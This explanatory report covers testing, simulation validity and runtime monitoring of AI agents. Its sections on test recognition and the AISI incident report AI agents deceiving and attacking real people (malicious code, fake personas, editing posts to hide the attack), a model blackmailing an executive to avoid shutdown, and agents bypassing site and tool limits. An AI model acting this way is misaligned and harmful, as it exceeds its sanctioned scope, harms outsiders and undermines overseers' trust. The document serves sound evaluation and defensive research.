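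*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near-collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found one in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while plain simulation found none with the same computing time.

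The 18% is not a failure rate, because the algorithm was steering the pilots towards near-collisions. The same article reports failure rates from separate simulations of a later prototype. In about six million encounters, ACAS X had a near-collision in 0.0174% and its predecessor, TCAS, in 0.0218%. In another set of 100,000 encounters, the figures were 1.87% and 4.11%. ACAS X had the lower rate in both sets, but its rate differed by a factor of 107 depending on which encounters were simulated.

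The examples showed that messages that worked for pairs of aircraft could fail with three. In some encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to keep the same climb rate. Following that advice brought them closer together without separating them vertically.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two searches for failures in commercial software for self-driving trucks. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

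| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | What the percentage means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | A failure rate below 0.15%, at 95% confidence |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | About 95% | How often the search succeeded |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | About 3% | How often the search succeeded |

The third method trains a generative neural network on the most dangerous error patterns found so far, then samples new patterns from it. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and more probable. The researchers judged that the truck could have braked in time in five of the nine collisions this method found. They assumed the worst error distribution that a sensor specification would allow, rather than measuring a real sensor, so the 0.15% applies to that assumed sensor.

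### From adversaries to a crash rate

A search for failures can also help estimate the failure rate. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses a trained adversary to guide importance sampling. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the University of Michigan used only data from dangerous moments to train simulated drivers to challenge self-driving cars.

The most informative recent study of this kind is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated town where the other drivers behave like real ones and occasionally overlook a neighbouring car. The researchers tuned these mistakes to match crash statistics from Michigan.

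Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how they speed up the test:

1. At each step, the software considers every manoeuvre that each nearby car could make. It multiplies the manoeuvre's normal probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test.
2. The car with the highest total becomes the adversary. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more often than normal, while all the others drive naturally.
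3. If there is a crash, its weight is the product, over all steps, of each manoeuvre's normal probability divided by its altered one.

About 3,500 laps gave an estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware, or one every 330 miles. The human rate used for comparison is 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, or one every 330,000 miles. Both are failure rates, since the weights undo the adversary's effect. Plain simulation would also have been feasible for Autoware, because a 10% error requires only 100 crashes, or about 33,000 miles. A system as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles, so the adversary would be much more useful for testing it.

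*TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulator, estimated Autoware's crash rate at 4.16 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. The new estimate is about 1,000 times the human rate. The ratio fell more because the human benchmark rose, from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, than because Autoware's estimated crash rate changed.

The chance of a crash in step 1 comes from a formal model of human driving, and Autoware can fail where a human wouldn't. According to the text, the adversary mixes natural and dangerous behaviour, which keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. But the printed formula contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000, so it can't be a probability. This looks like a misprint. If the natural part really were missing, the test could never produce a manoeuvre that is harmless according to the formal model but can make Autoware crash, so it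 would miss those crashes.

The test gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so the rate leaves out crashes that camera or radar errors would cause. The rate also covers only one route, in good weather by day. The test still uncovered faults that nobody had planned for, including one in which a car edging into a small roundabout made Autoware replan its path and then get stuck. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

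### Covering the possibilities

A tester can try to include each kind of situation at least once, instead of sampling situations by how often they occur. Coverage measures how close the tests come to this goal. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests have executed, and state coverage is the share of states they have visited. For the carts, two runs, one with A going first and one with B going first, are enough to visit every state except the collision. That is eight of the nine states, or 89% state coverage.

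Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a coverage-based test of 14 driving skills. For cars that cut in, they extracted 11,701 real examples and chose 36 combinations of distance and relative speed, with more in the riskier regions. They ran each combination three times. Autoware failed a skill if it collided in any of that skill's cases, and it passed six of the 14. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 26 of 33 cases, but this isn't a failure rate either, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases.

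They aimed for 95% confidence in each skill that a vehicle passes. Unlike the 95% for clean runs, this figure assumes that a vehicle that passes one case would also pass similar ones. They set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the 95% seems to mainly measure how much of the range they covered. The roundabout fault casts doubt on this assumption, since it appeared only when the two cars were in a very specific relative position.

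Robots that work with people need tests in which the people behave sensibly. A random generator might have a person reach for a table leg that the robot hasn't picked up yet, and most such runs end without testing anything interesting. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016) uses BDI agents to simulate the person and the surroundings while a robot helps to assemble a table. The tester varies the agents' beliefs. A simulated person who believes that the robot is ready will ask for a leg, while one who doesn't may wait or walk away. Once details such as positions and timing are added, the resulting sequence of actions drives the robot's real control code in a simulator.

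*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016) compared BDI agents with two other test generators in the table task and a home-care task. The BDI agents achieved about the same coverage as tests derived from timed automata by model checking, and better coverage than pseudorandom tests. The coverage measures included lines of code and combinations of the person's and robot's actions. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (2016), a learning algorithm chooses the agents' beliefs, using the coverage so far as feedback. These tests don't give a failure rate, because the generator doesn't choose each belief as often as real people hold it.

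### Agents that keep learning

The calculations for plain runs assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Blando and colleagues therefore reset the simulator and use a new random seed before every run. A language-model agent that keeps notes between runs breaks these assumptions, since later attempts may benefit from earlier ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical bounds on whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task within a given number of attempts depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

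Agents that learn from each other cause a bigger problem. Suppose each cart gets a reward for crossing quickly and becomes slightly bolder after every clean run. When each cart's probability of going has risen from 0.002 to 0.02, the chance of a collision has risen from 1/999 to 1/99. Three thousand clean early runs do not bound the later rate. Importance sampling has the same difficulty, because its weights require the normal probability of every manoeuvre, and those probabilities change as the other agents learn.

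The simplest solution is to stop all learning during the test. The estimate then applies only to that pair of carts. Training the same two carts again might produce a different pair, perhaps one in which both have learned that the other always gives way. To find out how often training goes wrong, the tester has to repeat the training as well as the runs. Ten trained pairs with 300 runs each make 3,000 runs, but only ten independent samples of the training. If training produces a dangerous pair one time in ten, there is still a 35% chance that all ten pairs will be safe. The tester would need 29 pairs, all of them safe, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten. That result no longer applies once the carts' owners let them learn again on the warehouse floor.

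## Judging whether a simulated test predicts real behaviour

If the refund agent handles 3,000 simulated chats without a wrong refund, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but only in the simulator. The rate in the real shop can differ for three reasons:

| What differs | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The real payment system sometimes times out, and the agent pays twice | Compare the simulator with recordings, and run the same scenarios in both |
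| The scenarios | Real impostors know their victim's address, while simulated ones guess | Compare the test cases with logs from real use |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent recognises the test and is more careful than usual | Change how realistic the test looks and see whether the behaviour changes |

### Simulators and the physical world

Calibration adjusts a simulator until it reproduces recorded data. Suppose a simulated cart travelling at 2 metres per second brakes at 2 m/s² and stops in 1 metre, but real carts need 1.25 metres. An engineer could weaken the simulated brakes to 1.6 m/s² or add a delay of an eighth of a second before they engage. Either change gives a stopping distance of exactly 1.25 metres. But at 3 metres per second, the weaker brakes give 2.81 metres and the delay gives 2.63. The engineer needs recordings at a speed not used in the calibration to find out which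 change is right, if either is.

Paired trials run the same scenario in the simulator and in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this for a self-driving car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated many versions of a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, then repeated selected ones on a test track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

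A false alarm in such a programme leads to one unnecessary track test. The other 6.7% are more worrying, because a team that trusts its simulator would never take those cases to the track. The researchers chose the cases and ran only a small number of them, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary roads.

If a team only wants to know which of several agents is best, the simulator just has to rank them correctly. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy and ran nine navigation agents in both. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. The agents had learned to slide along virtual walls, which took them through gaps where a real robot gets stuck. Changing the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. This is encouraging, but a simulator tuned to nine known results should also be tested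 on an agent that wasn't used in the tuning.

The sliding also shows why testers vary a simulator's fidelity one detail at a time. If switching a detail on or off changes the results, the simulator has to model that detail accurately. A simulator can rank agents correctly and still get their failure rates wrong, for example by multiplying every rate by five.

Testers can sort logged situations into the test's scenario categories and reweight the results by how often each category occurs in real use. Some situations won't fit any category. If 3% of real chats are of a kind the test never included, and the agent fails in 0.2% of the rest, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.2%.

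### Simulated tools and simulated customers

Test environments for language-model agents replace the physical world with software. In τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, the agent works for a shop or an airline and gets a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see, such as "you want to exchange the lamp, but only if the new one is cheaper". Afterwards, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

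The comparison is objective and easy to run, but it doesn't check the steps the agent took, and it can even reward doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that never acts scored 38% on the airline tasks. In many of those tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the database should stay unchanged.

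The simulated customer can distort the score in either direction. A language model playing an impostor may give up after one polite refusal, which makes the agent look safer than it is. A simulated customer who forgets to mention the lamp's price makes the agent fail through no fault of its own. Such mistakes matter most for τ-bench's consistency measure, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If the customer ruins 5% of attempts, even a perfect agent has only a 66% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.95⁸).

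Agent-SafetyBench covers more kinds of harm, with 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. Dantas and colleagues rate it among the six least bias-prone of the 38 studies they reviewed, and report that none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%. Those agents date from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to how current ones would score. A language model trained to judge safety assesses each run, because safety can't be determined from the final state of a database.

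Grading errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of chats, and the grader misses one failure in ten and wrongly flags 2% of the good chats. The measured failure rate is then 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged chats are false alarms. If the developers cut the true rate to 0.1%, the measured rate only falls to 2.1%, so a tenfold improvement looks minor. Testers can label a sample of chats by hand to estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them. In this example, subtracting 2 percentage points from the measured rate and dividing by 0.88 gives the true rate. But the grader's error rates may differ for a new agent, so the testers would need to label a new sample.

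Even with a perfect grader, an average over a few scenarios can mislead. Suppose a test measures how often agents cheat, using 25 scenarios with equal numbers of runs. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. On a different set of 25 scenarios, the first agent might score 0%, or much more than 4%.

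### Recognising a test

A low score may also mean that the agent noticed the test. Testers can measure this by searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or by asking the agent afterwards what the exercise was for. The search may miss cases because an agent can notice the test without writing it down. Asking can itself prompt the agent to suspect a test, so some agents may seem to have noticed when they hadn't.

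A fair measurement of whether an agent can recognise tests also has to include real conversations, since an agent that calls everything a test would otherwise get a perfect score. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later models may well do better.

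It is harder to establish how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour. In a fictional scenario where Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, Anthropic asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. But the researchers didn't assign those conclusions at random, and a run already heading for blackmail may have been more likely to include the statement that the situation was real. A cleaner experiment changes only what the agent has been told, as British researchers did after a test went wrong in July 2026.

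### An attack on a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data. It had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and left internet access on, partly so that agents could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

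AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven language models. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and created fake people to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

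AISI's own choices contributed to agents going out of bounds. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and the instructions didn't rule out deceiving people. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, so this 21% is not an ordinary failure rate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

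### Telling the agent that the target is real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had honestly mistaken them for characters, better information should have stopped it. AISI (2026) published an investigation of this question in October, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

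Software regularly replaces a long-running agent's transcript with a summary so that the language model can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with another language model simulating the tools' responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

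With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. The prohibition worked much better than the information, although with so few samples the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a rule would normally be in the instructions, where it might have had more effect, rather than in a summary.

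Anyone who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have concluded that it understood the limits. Five of the six other models tested showed the same gap between answers and actions, and only Opus 5.5 didn't attack. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the agent reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, including weaker ones.

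They also give weight to the fact that every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. I find this less persuasive because the maintainer was real, so good arguments were available for that conclusion and anyone arguing the opposite had to rely on bad ones. A replay with a target that was part of the exercise would be a better test, because a biased agent and a careless one should then make different mistakes. It is more telling that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, with no new evidence.

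### A hundred simulated attacks

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI built 100 cybersecurity challenges in Petri, a tool in which a language model plays the whole environment. Each starts with a summary of failed attempts on the permitted target, and the testers watch whether the agent turns on somebody else. Järviniemi and colleagues give these results for eight language models:

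| Language model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated in its reasoning that tool results were fake | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
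| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The attack evidently did not happen by chance, but the percentages don't apply to real tests, because the 60% comes from scenarios in which the permitted route has already failed, and not all real runs reach that point.

The last two rows, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, have the same score for different reasons, which a tester who recorded only whether an attack took place would miss. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, for instance because it couldn't get an account. A more capable successor might get past such obstacles, and in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) the attack rate rises from one OpenAI model to the next.

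Awareness of the test can bias these numbers in either direction. An agent that thinks its target is fake may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. It was still breaking its instructions, since the targets were out of scope even within the simulation. An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back, which would make its score too low. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models were much more suspicious and also attacked least.

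XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to training, which seems right on this evidence. One could investigate by adding or removing clues that a scenario is a test while keeping the task the same, much as the replay did with facts about the maintainer. Looking only at runs in which the agent voiced no suspicion wouldn't be enough, because those runs may differ in other ways too.

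### Realism and containment

Testing an agent in the real world leaves no simulation for it to notice, but its mistakes then affect real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of mistake on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the cases found so far much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

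In the earlier incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in a test environment run by another company had connected it to the open internet, and Claude models got into real computer systems as a result. Claude's behaviour was far more excusable in those incidents than Mythos 5's was in July. Still, they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's belief that nothing is real, even when the tester has encouraged that belief.

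A fully simulated internet prevents such accidents, but the agent may notice that it is simulated. In one of AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 examined a security certificate and concluded that it was connected to the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In another, it concluded that both the site and its certificate were fake. Opus 5 considered checking whether the certificate was mathematically valid, a property that a language model inventing plausible output would struggle to fake.

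AISI is now building finer network controls and requires a specific reason for granting internet access. If agents need to download tools, testers could provide a local copy of those tools and block everything else. This would be more realistic than having a language model invent every response, though the agent may notice that most of the internet is missing. That matters less when testing what an agent *can* do than what it *will* do, because an agent that knows it is being tested can usually still show its skills.

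### Simulated societies

Some researchers simulate people with language-model agents to study how opinions spread or how a town would respond to a new policy. They often validate such a simulation by checking that it reproduces a known overall pattern. But different individual behaviours can produce the same pattern, just as weak brakes and delayed braking can produce the same stopping distance.

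Suppose 500 of a town's 1,000 residents take the bus each day. In one simulation, every resident tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to ride. In another, the same 500 people always take the bus. Both roughly match the daily count, but over five working days about 31 residents never ride in the first simulation, compared with 500 in the second. A council estimating how many non-riders a campaign could reach would therefore get very different answers from the two simulations.

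Simulations that use language models are harder to judge because the models' training data may have described the pattern that the simulation is supposed to produce. La Malfa and colleagues warn that loose prompts, invented facts and unreliable memory also make it hard to tell real coordination from coincidence. One check is to deliver the agents' messages to the wrong recipients. If the pattern still appears, communication between the agents didn't cause it.

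A stronger check compares each agent with the person it simulates. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence about survey answers, which people give alone, but validating a simulated town would also require comparing what people and agents do after talking to their neighbours.

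## Monitoring an agent while it runs

A runtime monitor checks the chat that is actually taking place, which may be one that testers didn't think to simulate. It usually needs very little computing power because it reads the agent's trace one event at a time and doesn't search for other possible behaviours.

### A monitor with three states

The refund requirement, ¬refund W verified, needs a monitor with only three states. It starts in "unverified" and moves as follows:

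| State | After a successful identity check | After a refund | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Verified | Violated | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here it is on a good chat and a bad one:

| Chat | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply, verify, refund | Unverified | Verified | Verified |
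| Reply, refund, verify | Unverified | Violated | Violated |

The second chat still breaks the rule, because the identity check came too late. The monitor stores only its current state, so a chat with a thousand messages takes no more memory than a chat with three. The software can run a separate copy of the monitor for each customer, so that Bob can't get a refund because Ann passed the check.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

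A monitor usually has to give a verdict before the trace ends. The verdict is "true" if every continuation would satisfy the requirement, "false" if none would, and "not yet known" otherwise. For the refund monitor, these are the states "verified", "violated" and "unverified". Other requirements never get one or both of the definite verdicts:

| Requirement | Can a finite trace prove it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
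|---|---|---|
| ¬refund W verified | Yes | Yes |
| G ¬collision | No | Yes |
| F doneB | Yes | No |
| G F charging | No | No |

A monitor can't refute F doneB from a finite trace alone, because cart B might still finish later. If the monitor also has the nine-state table, it can return "false" as soon as the carts collide, because they can never leave the collision state CC.

Adding a deadline to a rule that something must "eventually" happen lets a monitor detect when the rule is broken. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a countdown for traffic rules such as "when the light is green and the way is clear, start moving within ten seconds". The countdown starts when both conditions are met, and the monitor reports a violation if time runs out before the car moves. The printed definition seems to allow one step too many, so with steps of a tenth of a second the car gets 10.1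 seconds. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a cruder method, adding one to a watchdog counter whenever a verdict is inconclusive.

Some monitors split "not yet known" into two verdicts, depending on whether the property would hold if the trace ended now. The verdict for an unverified chat without a refund is then "presumably true", and the verdict for F doneB is "presumably false" until B finishes.

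### Observing and enforcing

A monitor that only observes can raise an alarm or try to undo the damage, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An enforcing monitor can block an action before it happens. In the bad chat, it would block the refund and stay in the "unverified" state, and the agent could then verify the customer and try again.

A monitor that blocks actions can enforce a safety property, but it can't make an agent act. If the agent never verifies the customer, the monitor can block the refund forever without solving the customer's problem.

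Blocking can also come too late. Suppose a cart controlled by a learned policy is travelling at 3 metres per second, with a wall 5 metres ahead. At the start of each second, it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second, and it holds the new speed for that second. If the policy keeps the speed at 3, the cart doesn't hit the wall in the next second, so a monitor that checks only one step ahead allows this. That leaves 2 metres. Even at full braking, the cart covers those 2 metres in the next second and hits the wall in the following one.

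A shield avoids this by computing in advance which states are still safe. It uses the same kind of backward search as an ATL checker, first marking the crash states and then every state in which all choices lead to marked ones. If other agents are involved, a choice is safe only if it stays safe whatever they do. At speed v, this cart needs at least v(v − 1)/2 metres.

| Policy's choice at speed 3, 5 metres from the wall | New speed | Metres left | Metres needed | Shield |
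|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 1 | 6 | Overrides |
| Keep speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | Overrides |
| Slow down | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allows |

The shield guarantees that the cart never hits the wall, whatever the neural network does, so nobody has to verify the network. This guarantee holds only if the brakes and the distance sensor work as the formal model assumes. The backward search also faces state explosion, and a badly designed shield may keep the cart safe only by preventing it from making progress.

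Nobody has a comparable table of states for an agent that can send any email or run any program. Most monitors for language-model agents therefore check only whether the next action breaks a rule.

### Rules with a trigger

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced, is a small language for such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. A refund rule could be:

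```
rule @check_identity
trigger refund
check !customer_verified
enforce stop
end
```

A rule can stop the agent, require the user's approval, trigger a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. The software checks the rules before each action, after each result, and when the agent finishes. These checks take milliseconds.

The researchers tested AgentSpec on 750 risky programming requests and report that it prevented over 90% of unsafe runs. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts (79%). The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers also acted as the user who reviews flagged code, and they approved 58 of the 333 attempts as harmless. They had written the rules for the same risk categories they tested, so the rules would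 probably miss new kinds of risky code more often.

In a simulated household, the rules stopped the agent from completing any hazardous tasks in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules from descriptions and examples. Those rules caught 87% of risky code and 71% of household hazards, and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

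AgentSpec can detect violations that involve several actions, although critics often say it can't. A condition such as `customer_verified` is a Python function that can read the whole trace, but somebody has to write that function correctly. *VeriGuard* (2025) addresses this by having a language model write the policy as code. A program verifier then proves that the code meets a formal specification before the policy starts checking the agent's actions, though the specification may still be wrong.

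### Generating only permitted calls

Agent-C goes further than blocking, because it also searches for a permitted alternative. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe how it handles each tool call:

1. The language model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into logic.
3. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether the trace can still satisfy the rules.
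4. If it can, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the forbidden call and continue from there. Companies such as OpenAI don't give outsiders the access this requires, so for their models Agent-C has to request a whole new answer. For one small model, going back used up to 54% fewer output tokens than requesting a new answer.

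The rules can refer to data as well as the sequence of calls. For example, one rule lets the agent look up an order only after a successful identity check whose result matches the order's owner. This solves the problem of Ann and Bob without a separate monitor for each customer.

Step 3 in effect rejects only traces whose verdict is "false". If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, opening a file is allowed because the agent can still close it later. When the agent wants to finish, Agent-C checks whether the trace may end there. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error status, and the researchers' proof of compliance doesn't cover such runs.

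The evaluation of Agent-C used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers, plus 34 added tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without Agent-C, Sonnet followed the rules in only four of the 17 adversarial retail tasks.

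The 100% is not very surprising, because Agent-C never runs a call that breaks its rules and records an error if it runs out of attempts. The rules may still have gaps. Some require the customer's explicit approval, which the agent reports by calling a tool that merely records it. As described, nothing stops the agent from recording an approval the customer never gave. The rules also don't cover what the agent writes to the customer.

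### Warning before the violation

ProbGuard tries to predict violations. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It builds a Markov chain by counting how often one combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. While the agent works, the model checker PRISM computes from this chain the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, such as 90%, ProbGuard intervenes.

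A small set of recordings may not include a dangerous move that the agent could make, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every physically possible move. Suppose a state has three possible next states, one of them dangerous, and the agent has left it ten times without entering the dangerous one. The estimated probability of entering the dangerous state is then 1/13, or about 8%. After a thousand such departures, it would be about 0.1%.

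ProbGuard tested this on a household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its original level, though the agent can ignore the warning. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but left more tasks unfinished.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system without a language model. It warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, as much as 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold with no false alarms. But at the lowest reported threshold, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, one of them only 0.01 seconds ahead, too late to brake. Each chain was learned from only 30 runs, far too few for the statistical guarantee the method can give in principle.

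The prediction also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to what happens next. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on its whole transcript, so very different events can follow two moments with the same facts. If the developer replaces the language model, the old recordings may no longer predict the agent's behaviour well. AgentGuard, a related system, updates its probabilities during operation, which helps it adjust to such changes, but it has little data at first.

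### Several kinds of evidence at once

Some violations are visible only if a monitor combines information about place, time and text. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations in a war. It makes four calls:

1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
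2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It changes the cargo list. The cargo category stays the same, but the free-text description now mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call looks acceptable alone, but together they break the rule that a protected medical aircraft may not carry ammunition. The framework sends one stream of events to three monitors, one for location, one for order and timing, and one for text. It combines their results using the four verdicts described above, so the text classifier can return "presumably false" when its result is uncertain. The framework first tries each call on a copy of its records and runs it only if the combined verdict permits.

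The location monitor also treats computers as places. If the agent opens a connection to a partner organisation's server, a confidential record can then reach that server, so the monitor raises an alert before the record moves.

In three simulated domains, the full combination of monitors stopped every attack with no observed false alarms. With only one or two of the monitors, a substantial share of attacks still succeeded. When the framework refused an action, the run still reached a permitted outcome about four times in five. The researchers designed the scenarios and the monitors together, so these results mainly show that the combination works on the kind of problem it was built for.

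The framework needs complete logs. When a record has no known location, a requirement about its location treats it as not being anywhere forbidden. This makes sense for a record that doesn't exist yet, but a missing log entry could cause an existing record to be treated the same way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replays recorded runs from two security benchmarks through formal monitors, also treats trustworthy event records as a prerequisite for rules about an agent's history.

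*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that its generic rules raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs in that replay. If one run in a hundred were an attack and the monitor caught them all, only about one alarm in 30 would be genuine. Rules written for a particular company's tools should do better, but each company would need someone to write them.

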